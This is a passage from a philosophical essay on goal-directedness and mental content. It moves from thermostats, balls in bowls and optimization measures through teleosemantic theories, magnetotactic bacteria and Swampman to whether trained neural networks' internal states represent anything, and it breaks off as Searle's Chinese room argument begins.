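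The thermostat suggests where the behavioural view runs into trouble. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that signals from the goal guide purposeful behaviour, and this fits a torpedo that follows the noise of its target. But when a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, nothing in the room is at 20, so no signal can come from the goal. The 20 is only in the setting. If the boiler is broken, the thermostat will keep calling for heat all night, and the goal can still be read off the dial. So the thermostat can have a goal that is never reached, but only because of something inside it, and the behavioural view was supposed to explain goals without appealing to anything inside.

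### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers tried to describe goal-directed behaviour without requiring a target that sends signals. Drawing on Gerd Sommerhoff's work from 1950, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel named two properties, plasticity and persistence, which Okasha sets out. A system has plasticity if it can reach its goal from several starting points and by different routes. It has persistence if internal changes compensate for disturbances and keep it on course. Nagel's example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys pass more water when someone drinks a litre and less when she goes without.

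Experimenters can test for both properties, and the results sometimes show what the goal is. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, because experimenters can make them move by using artificial lamps. He thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely escape from predators. Either way, the benefit is different from the goal, which the lamp experiments reveal.

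Experiments don't always identify a single goal. A thermostat seems to aim at a room temperature of 20 degrees. But if someone holds a candle under it, the heating goes off and the room gets cold, which suggests that the thermostat aims only to keep its own sensor at 20. In an old-fashioned thermostat the sensor is a metal strip that bends as it warms, so perhaps the goal is to keep the strip bent by a certain amount. The thermostat's behaviour can't distinguish between these last two goals as long as the strip's temperature and bend always change together. Okasha considers this the basic weakness of behavioural definitions, since a system's actual behaviour fits many goals.

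He also doubts that the properties fit people very well. Some people pursue one thing briefly and then move on to another. When an attempt fails, a person may try another way, but she may also change her mind or give up. A student who drops out of medical school after a term did want to be a doctor, though she showed very little persistence.

The ball in the bowl raises the opposite difficulty. It reaches the bottom from any point on the rim, so it has plasticity. If someone flicks it halfway up the side, it rolls back down, so it seems to have persistence as well. Either the ball is pursuing a goal or the definition leaves something out.

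### Keeping the ball out

Rosenblueth and colleagues had one way to exclude the ball. They called behaviour passive if the object is not the source of the energy involved, and held that only active behaviour could be purposeful. The ball gets its energy from whoever lifted it to the rim. However, one of their examples of passive behaviour is a soaring bird, which controls the energy of the wind without supplying it, and a vulture soaring towards a carcass surely has a goal. The test also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A thermostat supplies hardly any of the energy that warms a room, unless we count the boiler as part of the system.

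Nagel added a third requirement, "orthogonality", to exclude things that reach their end state by simple physical law. Okasha calls it somewhat obscure. Roughly, the factors that compensate for each other must be able to vary independently. Whatever the amount of water in the blood, the kidneys could work fast, slowly or not at all, and they respond to the blood only because the body is organised in a particular way. The position of the ball in the bowl, by contrast, fixes how strongly gravity pulls it back towards the bottom, so the two can't vary separately.

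A simple way to apply this is to look for a link that someone could break. If an electrician cuts the wire between a thermostat and its boiler, the sensor and boiler still work, but the room's temperature will drift. The bowl has no such link. A critic can answer that the thermostat obeys physical law just as strictly. Once the thermostat is wired up, the sensor's temperature determines whether the heating is on. The sensor's temperature and the state of the heating are independent only if we compare this thermostat with others wired differently, and in that case we could also compare the bowl with bowls of other shapes.

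The electrician's test finds a real difference, since the thermostat has separable parts and the bowl does not. But no one could tell from a record of the room's temperature alone whether there was a wire. So the requirement excludes the ball by describing how a system works inside, and is no longer about behaviour alone.

Minsky observes that people seem to have a goal when they keep using different techniques to change their present situation into another one, and he asks what internal machinery could produce this behaviour. His answer is a "difference-engine", a simplified version of the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1957. The difference-engine contains a description of a wanted situation. At each step, it compares this with a description of the present situation, lists the differences, picks the most serious one and applies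 a method for reducing differences of that kind. If this makes things worse, it goes back and tries another method.

Each difference between the current situation and the goal becomes a subgoal. A woman in Boston who has to give a presentation in New York tomorrow is 200 miles from the meeting and hasn't finished her slides. To cover the distance she needs a train or a plane, and to take a plane she needs a way to get to the airport. In Minsky's terms, such a process has aim because it has a description of the outcome it works toward, resourcefulness because it has several methods, and persistence because it keeps applying them.

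Minsky also explains why forces are easy to mistake for goals. Both seem to aim in a direction and push back when deflected, and both have a strength and tend to last until their cause ends. The ball therefore looks as if it has a goal, but it contains no description of the bottom of the bowl and has no other methods to try. If there is a ridge across the bowl, the ball will rest behind it indefinitely. William James drew a similar contrast in 1890. Iron filings attracted to a magnet through a card stay pressed against the card, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon climbs over it or finds another way.

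Some systems that people readily credit with goals do poorly on Minsky's test. An ordinary thermostat has only one method, so if the boiler fails it has nothing else to try. A baby does much better at keeping its temperature steady, since it can sweat, pant or stretch out when hot and shiver or curl up when cold. Even the difference-engine can't plan several steps ahead, so it can't accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which Minsky regards as a severe limitation. For example, a child building an arch may have to take a block away before she can add the rest. A program that only takes steps that reduce the difference will leave the block where it is, much as the ball stays behind its ridge.

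The requirement of an inner description also needs more explanation than he gives. When an imaginary student asks whether a goal needs a full picture of the wanted situation, Minsky answers that a rough sketch, a list of properties or even a single property might do. By that standard, a dial set to 20 could be a description of a room at 20 degrees. It could also be just a part whose position affects when a switch closes, as the shape of the bowl affects where the ball stops. To decide between these, we would need to know what makes one thing a description of another.

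### Guidance from outside

Other writers think the explanation of goal-directedness lies outside the system. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, accept that persistence and plasticity are the marks of goal-directedness, and argue that a system can show them because it sits inside something larger that directs it. They call this view field theory.

Babcock and McShea's main example is a dung beetle, which takes a ball of dung from the pile and hurries away before other beetles can steal it. Polarised light from the sky keeps it on course over stones and through grass. When researchers blocked beetles' view of the sky with small shields, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea argue that no internal mechanism could keep the beetle on course alone. If its brain stored the whole series of steps, the first stumble could send it in the wrong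 direction for good. The beetle can recover because the light is still overhead wherever it ends up. Duke University's *Teleology*, McShea's summary of the theory, treats a homing torpedo in the same way, with the ship's noise as the guiding field.

Field theory counts the ball as goal-directed. Babcock and McShea say that even a rock falling down a well is goal-directed to a minimal degree, because gravity directs it towards the bottom. The ball is a better example because it returns after a flick. On their account, a system has agency to the extent that the fields directing it lie inside it. The rock has none, because it controls no part of itself. A current can carry a swimmer away from the shore against her will, but if she swims out to escape some noisy children, states of her own brain direct her muscles, so she is acting as an agent. A bacterium swimming towards food also has some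 agency, because it controls its own flagellum, the whip-like tail that drives it.

This is a reasonable way to accept the ball as goal-directed and still distinguish it from a person. It is less clear that being inside a field is what makes something goal-directed. McShea denies that a helium atom in a balloon is goal-directed, although moving the balloon three centimetres to the left moves the atom, on average, by the same amount. According to the Duke University summary, goal-directed systems need a delicate balance between direction from above and freedom to wander. But under the theory, a rock in a narrow well is goal-directed even though it has very little freedom to wander.

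A field also doesn't determine what the goal is. If someone swapped the wires from the torpedo's two microphones, it would turn away from the ship in the same field of sound. The noise indicates where the ship is, but the wiring determines whether the torpedo seeks or avoids it. Babcock and McShea partly concede this when they say that a field's properties can't determine whether something entering it will behave in a goal-directed way. So the field explains how a system can recover from its errors, but what counts as an error depends on what is inside the system.

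### Measuring how far a system gets

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it would help to have a number. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one, in an essay called *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a list of the possible outcomes and an ordering of them from best to worst. The score, in bits, is

log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one).

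An outcome in the best half of those possible scores 1 bit, and one in the best quarter scores 2. An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is ten 2s multiplied together. If a chess program has 32 legal moves and finds the best one, its choice scores 5 bits.

Suppose someone divides the inside of the bowl into 1,024 patches of equal area and ranks them by height, with the lowest as the best. The ball comes to rest in the lowest patch and scores 10 bits, as much as two perfect moves in such positions. If she divides the bowl into about a million patches instead, and the ball still stops in the lowest, it scores 20 bits for the same behaviour.

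The ordering causes a further problem, because anything, even Dennett's lectern, gets a high score if someone ranks whatever happened as the best outcome. Yudkowsky proposes inferring the ordering from part of the evidence and using it to predict the rest. This deals with orderings made up after the event, but it doesn't exclude the ball, because anyone who has watched it roll a few times can infer that lower is better and predict where it will stop next.

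Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, raised a different problem in 2018 in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. Of all the places the water in a bottle could be, very few are inside the bottle, and without the cap much of it might well have ended up elsewhere. By this measure, the cap is very good at keeping water in, but nobody thinks it is trying to. Filan also mentioned his liver, which helps to keep his bank balance up because he couldn't earn money without it, even though it isn't directed at the balance.

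Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations into a much smaller target set, and that continues to do so when disturbed. This excludes the capped bottle, because the cap does nothing to bring back water that spills. A builder and a building site together qualify, since they move from many possible heaps of material to a finished house, and the builder will repair a wall that blows down. Flint treats the builder and the site as one system, so he doesn't have to decide in advance which part is the agent.

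Flint accepts that a ball rolling in a valley is an optimising system. He distinguishes it from more impressive ones partly by asking whether a small change would give the system a different target. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature the room settles at, but making the ball settle somewhere else would require reshaping the valley. This is one of the better tests because it concerns what happens when someone intervenes and doesn't require a theory of what the dial means. It does require knowing where to intervene, and it could give an odd result for a living thing whose goals are hard to change, such as a salmon, which seeks its home stream whether or not anyone knows how to make it seek another.

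### Whatever does the work

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the same approach to intelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but unlike a rock, each turns some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent. They divide this work into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about some outcomes instead of others).

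Their examples are deliberately unlike people. The stock market does the work of predicting short-term share prices, because anyone who can see that a price is wrong can make money by correcting it. The chess program Stockfish does the work of steering a chess game. Whatever its human opponent tries, short of turning it off, the game ends with the opponent's king in checkmate. They see no point in looking for a learning module or a "spark of desire" that the two must share.

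Okasha draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same sort of variety. A tadpole grows into a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds its stream, but a biologist who understands how one of these works learns nothing about the others. Okasha takes this as a reason to doubt that goal-directed things form a natural kind, a class that exists regardless of how people sort things. He suggests that people may group them together only because they all remind us of someone with an aim. He thinks they could still form a natural kind if each has an inner representation of its goal that helps produce its behaviour.

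The engine comparison partly answers this objection. Engineers find the category of engines useful even though dissecting a hamster won't teach them how a rocket works. But the answer is complete only if there is also something worth knowing about everything that predicts or steers. The If Anyone Builds It supplement offers two candidates. The first is that good predictors of the same thing tend to agree, because people can score predictions objectively against what happens. The second is that steering has no such standard, since two equally skilled generals may be trying to win the war for opposite sides.

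The supplement supports this division with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much it is worth. Aesop's fox leaps for some grapes, fails to reach them and decides that they are sour. If a rabbit then offers to fetch them for almost nothing and the fox refuses, he either wasted effort on jumping or is now giving up grapes he could have for almost nothing. The theorem is informative about creatures that face many such choices. By itself it excludes very little, because one can always write a utility function that gives the highest number to whatever a system did, and this is as easy for the ball as for the fox.

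Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably say that the ball steers, but very little. It steers only its own position, and only towards the bottom, and a finger or a small ridge is enough to stop it. A thermostat copes with open windows and cold nights but not with a candle held next to it. Stockfish overcomes a much wider and more hostile range of disturbances, because it wins against opponents who can choose any legal move and are doing their best to stop it. Ranking systems by the disturbances they can overcome gives a more sensible order than counting bits, and it predicts how hard each system would be to stop.

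Defining goal-directedness as a pattern of behaviour still can't explain the woman who looks for her lost key for a minute and then gives up, or what made the key the thing she was looking for. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence avoids this problem because they don't offer it as an account of what the word has always meant. "Words are just words," the If Anyone Builds It supplement says, and people may define intelligence differently for other purposes. That is sensible, given that their concern is what powerful machines will do. But someone can agree with every claim they make about Stockfish's play and still deny that any state of the program is about the queen it is trying to take.

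## The view that a system must be able to get things wrong

Suppose a bug makes a chess program record its opponent's queen on d4 when it is really on d5. The program will then play moves that make sense only for a position that isn't on the board. Many philosophers think that a state of the program can be about the queen only if this sort of failure is possible. On their view, real beliefs and desires are inner states with content, and a state has content only if it can fail to fit the world, as a belief does when it is false or a desire does when it is unsatisfied.

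Anyone who holds this view has to explain how a physical thing can be wrong. It isn't enough that its makers or users would call it wrong, because then its content is only derived. Since the 1970s, philosophers have tried to explain error in terms of causes, learning and natural selection, without assuming that anything already has thoughts.

### Tree rings, flies and pellets

A tree usually adds one ring a year, so twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years. In an exceptionally bad year it may add none, and a forester who counts the rings will then get the age wrong. The mistake is the forester's, because the stump only has the rings that grew. Rings mean a tree's age only in the way that smoke means fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that this kind of meaning, called natural meaning, never produces falsehoods.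 Beliefs are often false, so a belief can't simply be a state that correlates with something.

The simplest attempt to build beliefs out of correlations is the crude causal theory, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor called it. Robert Cummins sums it up in *Covariance II* as the view that a mental symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. Consider a frog, which flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Flies usually cause the visual state that triggers the tongue, but Bergman notes that a stray pellet from an air gun might cause it just as reliably. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or pellet" and the frog is right both times, although we would naturally say that the state means "fly" and that the frog is mistaken about the pellet. The theory turns every apparent mistake into part of the meaning in this way. Fodor called this the disjunction problem,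 after the term for a statement with "or" in it.

The problem also arises when nobody makes a mistake. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes people think of dogs, but the thought of a dog doesn't mean "dog or question about Fido". Whenever someone sees a dog, the dog affects her brain only through a pattern of light on her retina, so a causal theory also has to explain why her thought is about the dog and not the pattern.

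An obvious repair is to say that a state means only what causes it in good conditions. Someone may take a fox for a dog at dusk but not at noon, so the state would mean "dog". But at noon the state is also caused by the patterns that dogs produce on the retina, so it could mean those patterns instead. Fodor also asked why the state should keep its noon meaning when the light fades. Perhaps it means "dog" at noon and "dog or fox" at dusk, and then taking a fox for a dog at dusk is still not a mistake. The repair therefore needs a reason why good conditions determine the meaning. Many philosophers have looked for one in biological functions, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood.

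### States with a job to do

Dretske began with a strict notion of information, which he called indication. A state indicates something if, in the circumstances, the state never occurs without it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his example of a doorbell. In his neighbourhood a doorbell rang only when a person was pressing it, so its ringing indicated that someone was at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. A state cannot indicate falsely, but it can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do so. Dretske proposed that a representation is a state with this function.

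In his later work, such functions come from learning. Suppose a young bird eats an orange butterfly that makes it sick. The brain state that occurs when the bird sees such butterflies then comes to make it turn away. Learning has given the state this effect because of what the state indicates. If a harmless butterfly with the same markings later triggers the state, the bird has made a mistake.

Fodor objected that the harmless butterfly would have set off the same state if it had turned up during the learning, so it is unclear why we should say that the bird learned to recognise sickening butterflies rather than butterflies of either sort. Appealing to what a teacher meant a human pupil to learn does not help, because it relies on the teacher's thoughts, and the theory is supposed to explain thoughts. There is also no clear moment when learning stops and mistakes become possible. Godfrey-Smith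 (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thought some of its failures pointed towards a better theory.

Ruth Millikan's account explains what a state means more by how other parts of a system use it than by what causes it. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive when there really was danger, so the splash means that there is danger here and now. It can mean this even if most splashes are false alarms. Dretske's notion of indication cannot account for such a signal. DeLancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* illustrates this point with very cautious warning signals.

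Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys in Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkey survive. In the frog, the machinery that catches prey uses the frog's internal state as the monkey uses the call. That machinery fed the frog's ancestors only when they snapped at food, so for Millikan the state means that frog food is in front of the frog, and it is mistaken when the object is a pellet.

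Papineau similarly takes a desire's content to be the effect that selection or learning favoured it for producing. On his account, a belief's content is roughly the condition under which acting on the belief is guaranteed to satisfy the desire. If a hungry man goes to the fridge, his belief is that there is food in it, because his desire will be satisfied only if there is. The account works less well for new desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who wants to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. No process favoured that desire for its effects. Papineau could reply that people build new desires from concepts that got their contents from older ones, but nobody has worked this out in detail.

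Paul Pietroski attacked Millikan's account with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects them from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means that there are fewer snorf this way, and no kimu represents red at all. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would run towards it. Millikan accepts the result and argues that a state need not represent what causes it, since a tortoise can't see that its food is nourishing.

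Karen Neander sides with Pietroski. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what natural selection favoured the system for responding to, and a system can respond only to what affects it. Red affects the kimu's eyes, but the absence of snorf doesn't. The frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but not to food value, so the state means that something small, dark and moving is there. The frog is then right about the pellet. It can still be wrong, since a frog with a certain kind of brain damage will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Neander's version fits better with the explanations of vision given by scientists, who usually suppose that the brain works out an object's visible features first, while Millikan's better explains why frogs have the response. Bergman thinks there may be no precise answer about what the frog's state means, but that this is no worse than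 ordinary vagueness and need not extend to human beliefs.

### Fodor's alternative

Fodor wanted to explain content without functions. He noticed that foxes cause thoughts of dogs only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing them, foxes would stop too, but people could learn to tell foxes apart and dogs would still cause them. On his theory, a symbol means "dog" if it meets three conditions:

- It is a law that dogs cause the symbol.
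- Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
- This dependence holds at a given moment, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

He needed the last condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell makes the dogs salivate only because food did so earlier, but their salivating doesn't mean "food".

Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence gives the right answer for dogs and foxes if the thinker can tell them apart in good light. It does worse with things that the thinker can't distinguish. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once lumped together as jade. If either had stopped causing thoughts of jade, the other would have stopped too, so the dependence runs both ways, whereas Fodor requires it to run only one way. The same problem arises with the frog, which can't tell flies from pellets. Another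 difficulty is that an electrode could presumably set off the same brain state whether or not dogs ever did. Critics also ask why foxes should cause the symbol only because dogs do. The obvious explanation is that the symbol already means "dog", but Fodor can't use it because his theory is supposed to explain how the symbol gets that meaning.

None of these theories has won general agreement. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosophy blog post, reports a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers, where Fodor taught. They took it for granted that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem, but the post credits the theories with important progress.

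### A bacterium in the wrong hemisphere

Some bacteria contain crystals of magnetite, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field like a compass needle. They live where water meets mud and do best with very little oxygen. Kirschvink explains in *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* that the field slopes downwards towards the north in the northern hemisphere. A bacterium in oxygen-rich water there can get back to the mud by swimming north along the field. In the southern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the south, and bacteria there usually swim south.

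If someone moves a northern bacterium to a southern pond, it will still swim towards magnetic north, but this now takes it up into water with more oxygen, which may kill it. Dretske, who was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", discussed a similar case in which someone lures the bacterium upwards with a bar magnet. Whether the bacterium in the southern pond has made a mistake depends on what its alignment represents.

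The crude causal theory implies that the alignment represents the local magnetic field, because the field causes it. On this theory, the bacterium has the field's direction right and dies only through bad luck.

Dretske thought his own theory gave no clear answer. The crystals' function could be to indicate where there is less oxygen or to indicate magnetic north, since selection favoured them for doing the first by doing the second. Adding a light sensor to the bacterium wouldn't help, because the state might then just mean "magnetic north or dim light". So in 1986 Dretske required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, which leaves no fixed list of nearby causes that its state could mean instead. The bacterium can't learn any, so its state has no definite content that could be wrong. Dretske later dropped this as a general requirement, perhaps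 because it would have ruled out innate perception, but he still held that content explains behaviour only if learning has been involved.

Millikan has no such hesitation. The parts of the bacterium that use the alignment to swim, she writes, "don't care at all" whether the magnet points to magnetic north or to the North Star. They keep the bacterium alive only if the magnet points towards less oxygen, so on her view the alignment represents the direction of less oxygen. The alignment is therefore wrong in the southern pond, where the magnet points towards more oxygen.

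Neander's rule gives a different result, at least if a chain of crystals counts as a perceptual system. Oxygen doesn't turn the crystals, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. They respond to the magnetic field, which still points north in the southern pond, so the journey south doesn't produce an error. A bar magnet would produce one, though, if selection favoured responding to the field around the bacterium as a means of responding to the earth's field.

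Fodor's conditions also support the view that the alignment represents the magnetic field rather than oxygen. Moving the bacterium breaks the link between the field and oxygen, but the field still turns the crystals. If the field stopped turning them, the alignment would have no connection with oxygen.

| Account | What the alignment represents | Is the bacterium wrong in the southern pond? |
|---|---|---|
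| Crude causal theory | The local magnetic field | No |
| Dretske | Nothing definite | No clear error |
| Millikan | The direction of less oxygen | Yes |
| Neander | Magnetic north | No |
| Fodor | The local magnetic field | No |

Millikan's account is the only one in the table that clearly counts the bacterium as making a mistake, and many people would agree that it makes one. But calling this a mistake may not explain anything, since one simple mechanism accounts for the whole journey, as Bennett said of the thermostat. Tyler Burge makes a more general version of this complaint, arguing that people should attribute representations only where doing so helps with distinctively psychological explanations. He objects that theories like Millikan's apply to bacteria and even plants. He would draw the line at perceptual constancy, such as the ability to see a person as the same size while she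 walks away and her image on the retina shrinks. Some defenders of these theories accept that bacteria have representations, while Peter Schulte suggests adding Burge's requirement to a theory based on functions.

The real bacteria are also more complicated than the philosophical example. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* describes a northern species that swims south, although researchers had assumed that such bacteria there swim north. On Millikan's theory, what the alignment represents in this species depends on how swimming south helped its ancestors, which a philosopher can't work out from the direction alone.

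All these theories also have trouble with mistakes that happen every time, much more than with occasional ones. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) considers the possibility that nothing is really coloured. Everyone's experience of a ripe tomato would then be wrong, and always in the same way. But if experiences of red reliably track some property of surfaces, Dretske, Fodor and Millikan would find it hard to avoid saying that the experiences represent that property and are therefore correct.

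### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a freak accident in a swamp that produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to discuss philosophy, and nobody notices any difference. But he has no ancestors, has never learned anything and was not designed by anyone. On theories that base content on a history of selection or learning, his brain states have no functions and therefore no content, so he has no belief about a car even when he jumps out of its way. Davidson also thought that content depends on history, though for different reasons, and reached the same conclusion. Fodor could disagree, because his conditions for content are about what would cause what now.

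On any view, Swampman can't remember Davidson's childhood, and if he thinks he is going home to his wife, he is wrong, because he has no wife. But many people find it incredible that he has no thoughts even about the car in front of him.

Dretske tried to weaken this intuition by imagining another accident, in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old Tercel, except that the needle of the fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. People are inclined to say that the gauge is broken, but Dretske replies that it can't be, since nothing ever gave it the job of measuring fuel. If intuition is wrong about the gauge, it may be wrong about Swampman too. This is persuasive about gauges, but someone can accept it and still think that minds are different. Swampman's brain is exactly like Davidson's, so perhaps he has the experience of seeing red. If he does, it presumably seems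 to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske denies that Swampman has any experiences, while Neander and Papineau allow that a being might have experiences without having real intentional states.

Millikan and Neander also compare content to water. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that contained no hydrogen, but they were imagining something impossible, because water is H₂O. Similarly, people may easily imagine that Swampman has thoughts, but they are wrong if having thoughts depends on a being's history. Papineau makes the weaker claim that his theory is about what thoughts are in the actual world, so it doesn't matter if a merely possible being could have them without a history. Schulte objects that a theory of what content *is* can't allow for such a being.

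The comparison with water is fair, but chemists had independent evidence that water is H₂O. The historical theories would need to be about as successful with ordinary cases, such as frogs and people, before they could justify rejecting such a strong intuition, and their defenders still disagree about how to interpret the frog case.

Another response changes what counts as a function. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait's function is whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions from the start. Nicholas Shea holds that a state can get its function from its past contributions to an individual's own survival, as well as from natural selection and learning. On Shea's view, Swampman would have no thoughts when he first appears, but would begin to acquire them after his internal states had helped him survive a few dangers.

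### Knowing that one can be wrong

Davidson required more than the possibility of error. In *Thought and Talk* and *Rational Animals*, he argued that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false, and that only creatures with language can understand this. In the philosopher Adina Roskies's reconstruction, *Davidson's Master Argument*, a creature must have beliefs to want, hope or fear anything. To have beliefs, it needs a concept of objective truth, the idea that things are a certain way whatever anyone thinks, and it can't have that concept without language. So, on this argument, a creature without language has no beliefs, desires or similar attitudes.

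The blog Notes from the Wired recounts Davidson's example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket. He looks, finds nothing and is surprised. Without a belief about the coin, he would not have been surprised. Davidson thought that surprise involves noticing a contrast between what one believed and what turned out to be true, which requires the idea of a belief. He thought that language provides this idea. Two people who talk about the same thing can disagree about it, so they have a use for distinguishing how it is from how one of them believes it to be.

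In 1992 Davidson argued that other people also help to settle what a thought is about. A person's brain reacts both to a dog and to the light from it, but two people looking from different places react to different light from the same dog. He called this triangulation. It offers an explanation of why thoughts are about things rather than patterns on the retina, but it implies that a creature that had never met another would have no definite thoughts.

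Animals and infants are the main counterexamples. If a dog digs for a bone it buried, finds nothing, then sniffs about and tries a little further along, it seems to have been wrong and to have corrected itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that human infants appear to have sophisticated representational abilities before they can speak, and that thinking creatures seem to have evolved before communication did. Davidson can reply that the dog merely changes state, without any idea that its earlier state was false. But it is hard to see why the dog needs this idea to have been wrong, since a person can add up a bill incorrectly without thinking about the nature of error.

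The demand is also hard to reconcile with what children can do. In a standard test, a child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave, then watches someone else move it to a cupboard. Most three-year-olds say that the first person will look in the cupboard, where the toy now is. Most children don't say that she will look in the box until they are about four. If having beliefs required a full understanding of false belief, many children who already talk would have no beliefs. Roskies distinguishes this demand from Davidson's weaker requirement of a concept of objective truth. A three-year-old who says "No, it's *not* a doggy" may well meet that requirement. Davidson's argument explains what it takes to reflect on one's beliefs more convincingly than it explains what it takes to have them.

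### Makers, teachers and training

A thermostat's readings, like a thermometer's, can be wrong only because its makers gave it a function, so a theory of original intentionality can't rely on that function. Shea allows that some designed systems represent, but he also requires a system to produce an outcome in response to more than one kind of input. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also responds to light only just does. An ordinary thermostat responds only to temperature, so it seems to fail for the same reason as the first plant.

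Trained neural networks have a different sort of history. A language model starts with random numerical settings. A training program compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually comes next, then adjusts every setting slightly to make that word more probable. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the text and the rule for adjusting the settings, but don't normally choose what any particular internal state responds to. If a state helps the model predict, training tends to strengthen it, and later parts of the network come to rely on it.

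Training looks a lot like what Dretske and Millikan describe. It gives a state its influence because of what the state indicates, and the parts of the network that produce and use the state have developed together. Historical theories have only ever required that the selection not depend on anyone's thoughts. It doesn't have to be evolutionary, and Millikan, Papineau and Dretske all accept some forms of learning. Justin Garson goes further and counts processes in the brain that keep some connections and drop others, without copying any of them. His addition matters here because training changes a single network instead of breeding from the best of many.

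Critics can object that the engineers have the same role as Fodor's teacher. A prediction counts as wrong only because the engineers chose to reward matching the text, so its content is as derived as the thermostat's. This seems right about the goal of the whole system, but not obviously about its internal states. A farmer who breeds sheepdogs decides which dogs have puppies, but we wouldn't conclude that a dog's perception of a sheep is the farmer's. Burge's objection is harder to answer with this example, because it doesn't depend on where the function came from. The states would also have to contribute to psychological explanations, and a history of being useful doesn't guarantee that they do.

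A network could also have its own Swampman, if randomly generated settings happened to match a trained model's exactly. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online discussion, one participant ascribes meaning to Swampman's thoughts because people can still understand them well as optimised to fit the world. Another replies that this gives up the historical theory for the intentional stance, since the content no longer depends on an actual process of optimisation. The reply is correct. Anyone who thinks a network's states get their content from their training history has to say that the accidental copy's states have none, even though the copy would answer every question identically.

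Even if the history counts, it may not give the states the contents people expect. Language models represent places consistently, according to the work by Gurnee and Tegmark that List cites, but the training rewarded predictions about text. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false. If a model gives that sentence a high probability because people often write it, the model's state may correctly represent what people write, or it may misrepresent the wall. This is the frog's problem again, with text in place of small dark things and the world in place of food. On a theory like Neander's, the states probably represent features of text, because text is all that affects the network. Millikan's theory more easily allows them to represent the world, provided that facts about places help explain why relying on these states led to good predictions.

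Developers also train models in other ways, such as by rewarding code that passes tests when it runs. A state that tracks whether a program will crash then has its influence partly because of how programs actually behave, and not only because of what people write about them. States within one model could therefore have quite different contents, depending on which training shaped them and how the rest of the network uses them.

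## The view that only conscious or living things can mean or want anything

A system could meet Dretske's, Millikan's or Fodor's conditions for having content without feeling anything or being alive. Some philosophers think this shows that these theories leave out the most important part. One group holds that mental states are about things only because of consciousness. Another, which includes some biologists, holds that only living things have goals, because only they have anything to lose. Both groups deny that a thermostat or a chess program wants anything, but they can disagree about whether a bacterium does.

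### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) starts from a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this will say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants. Searle argues against the claim, which he calls strong AI, that a computer with the right program literally understands the story. He doesn't object to weak AI, which treats programs as tools for studying the mind.

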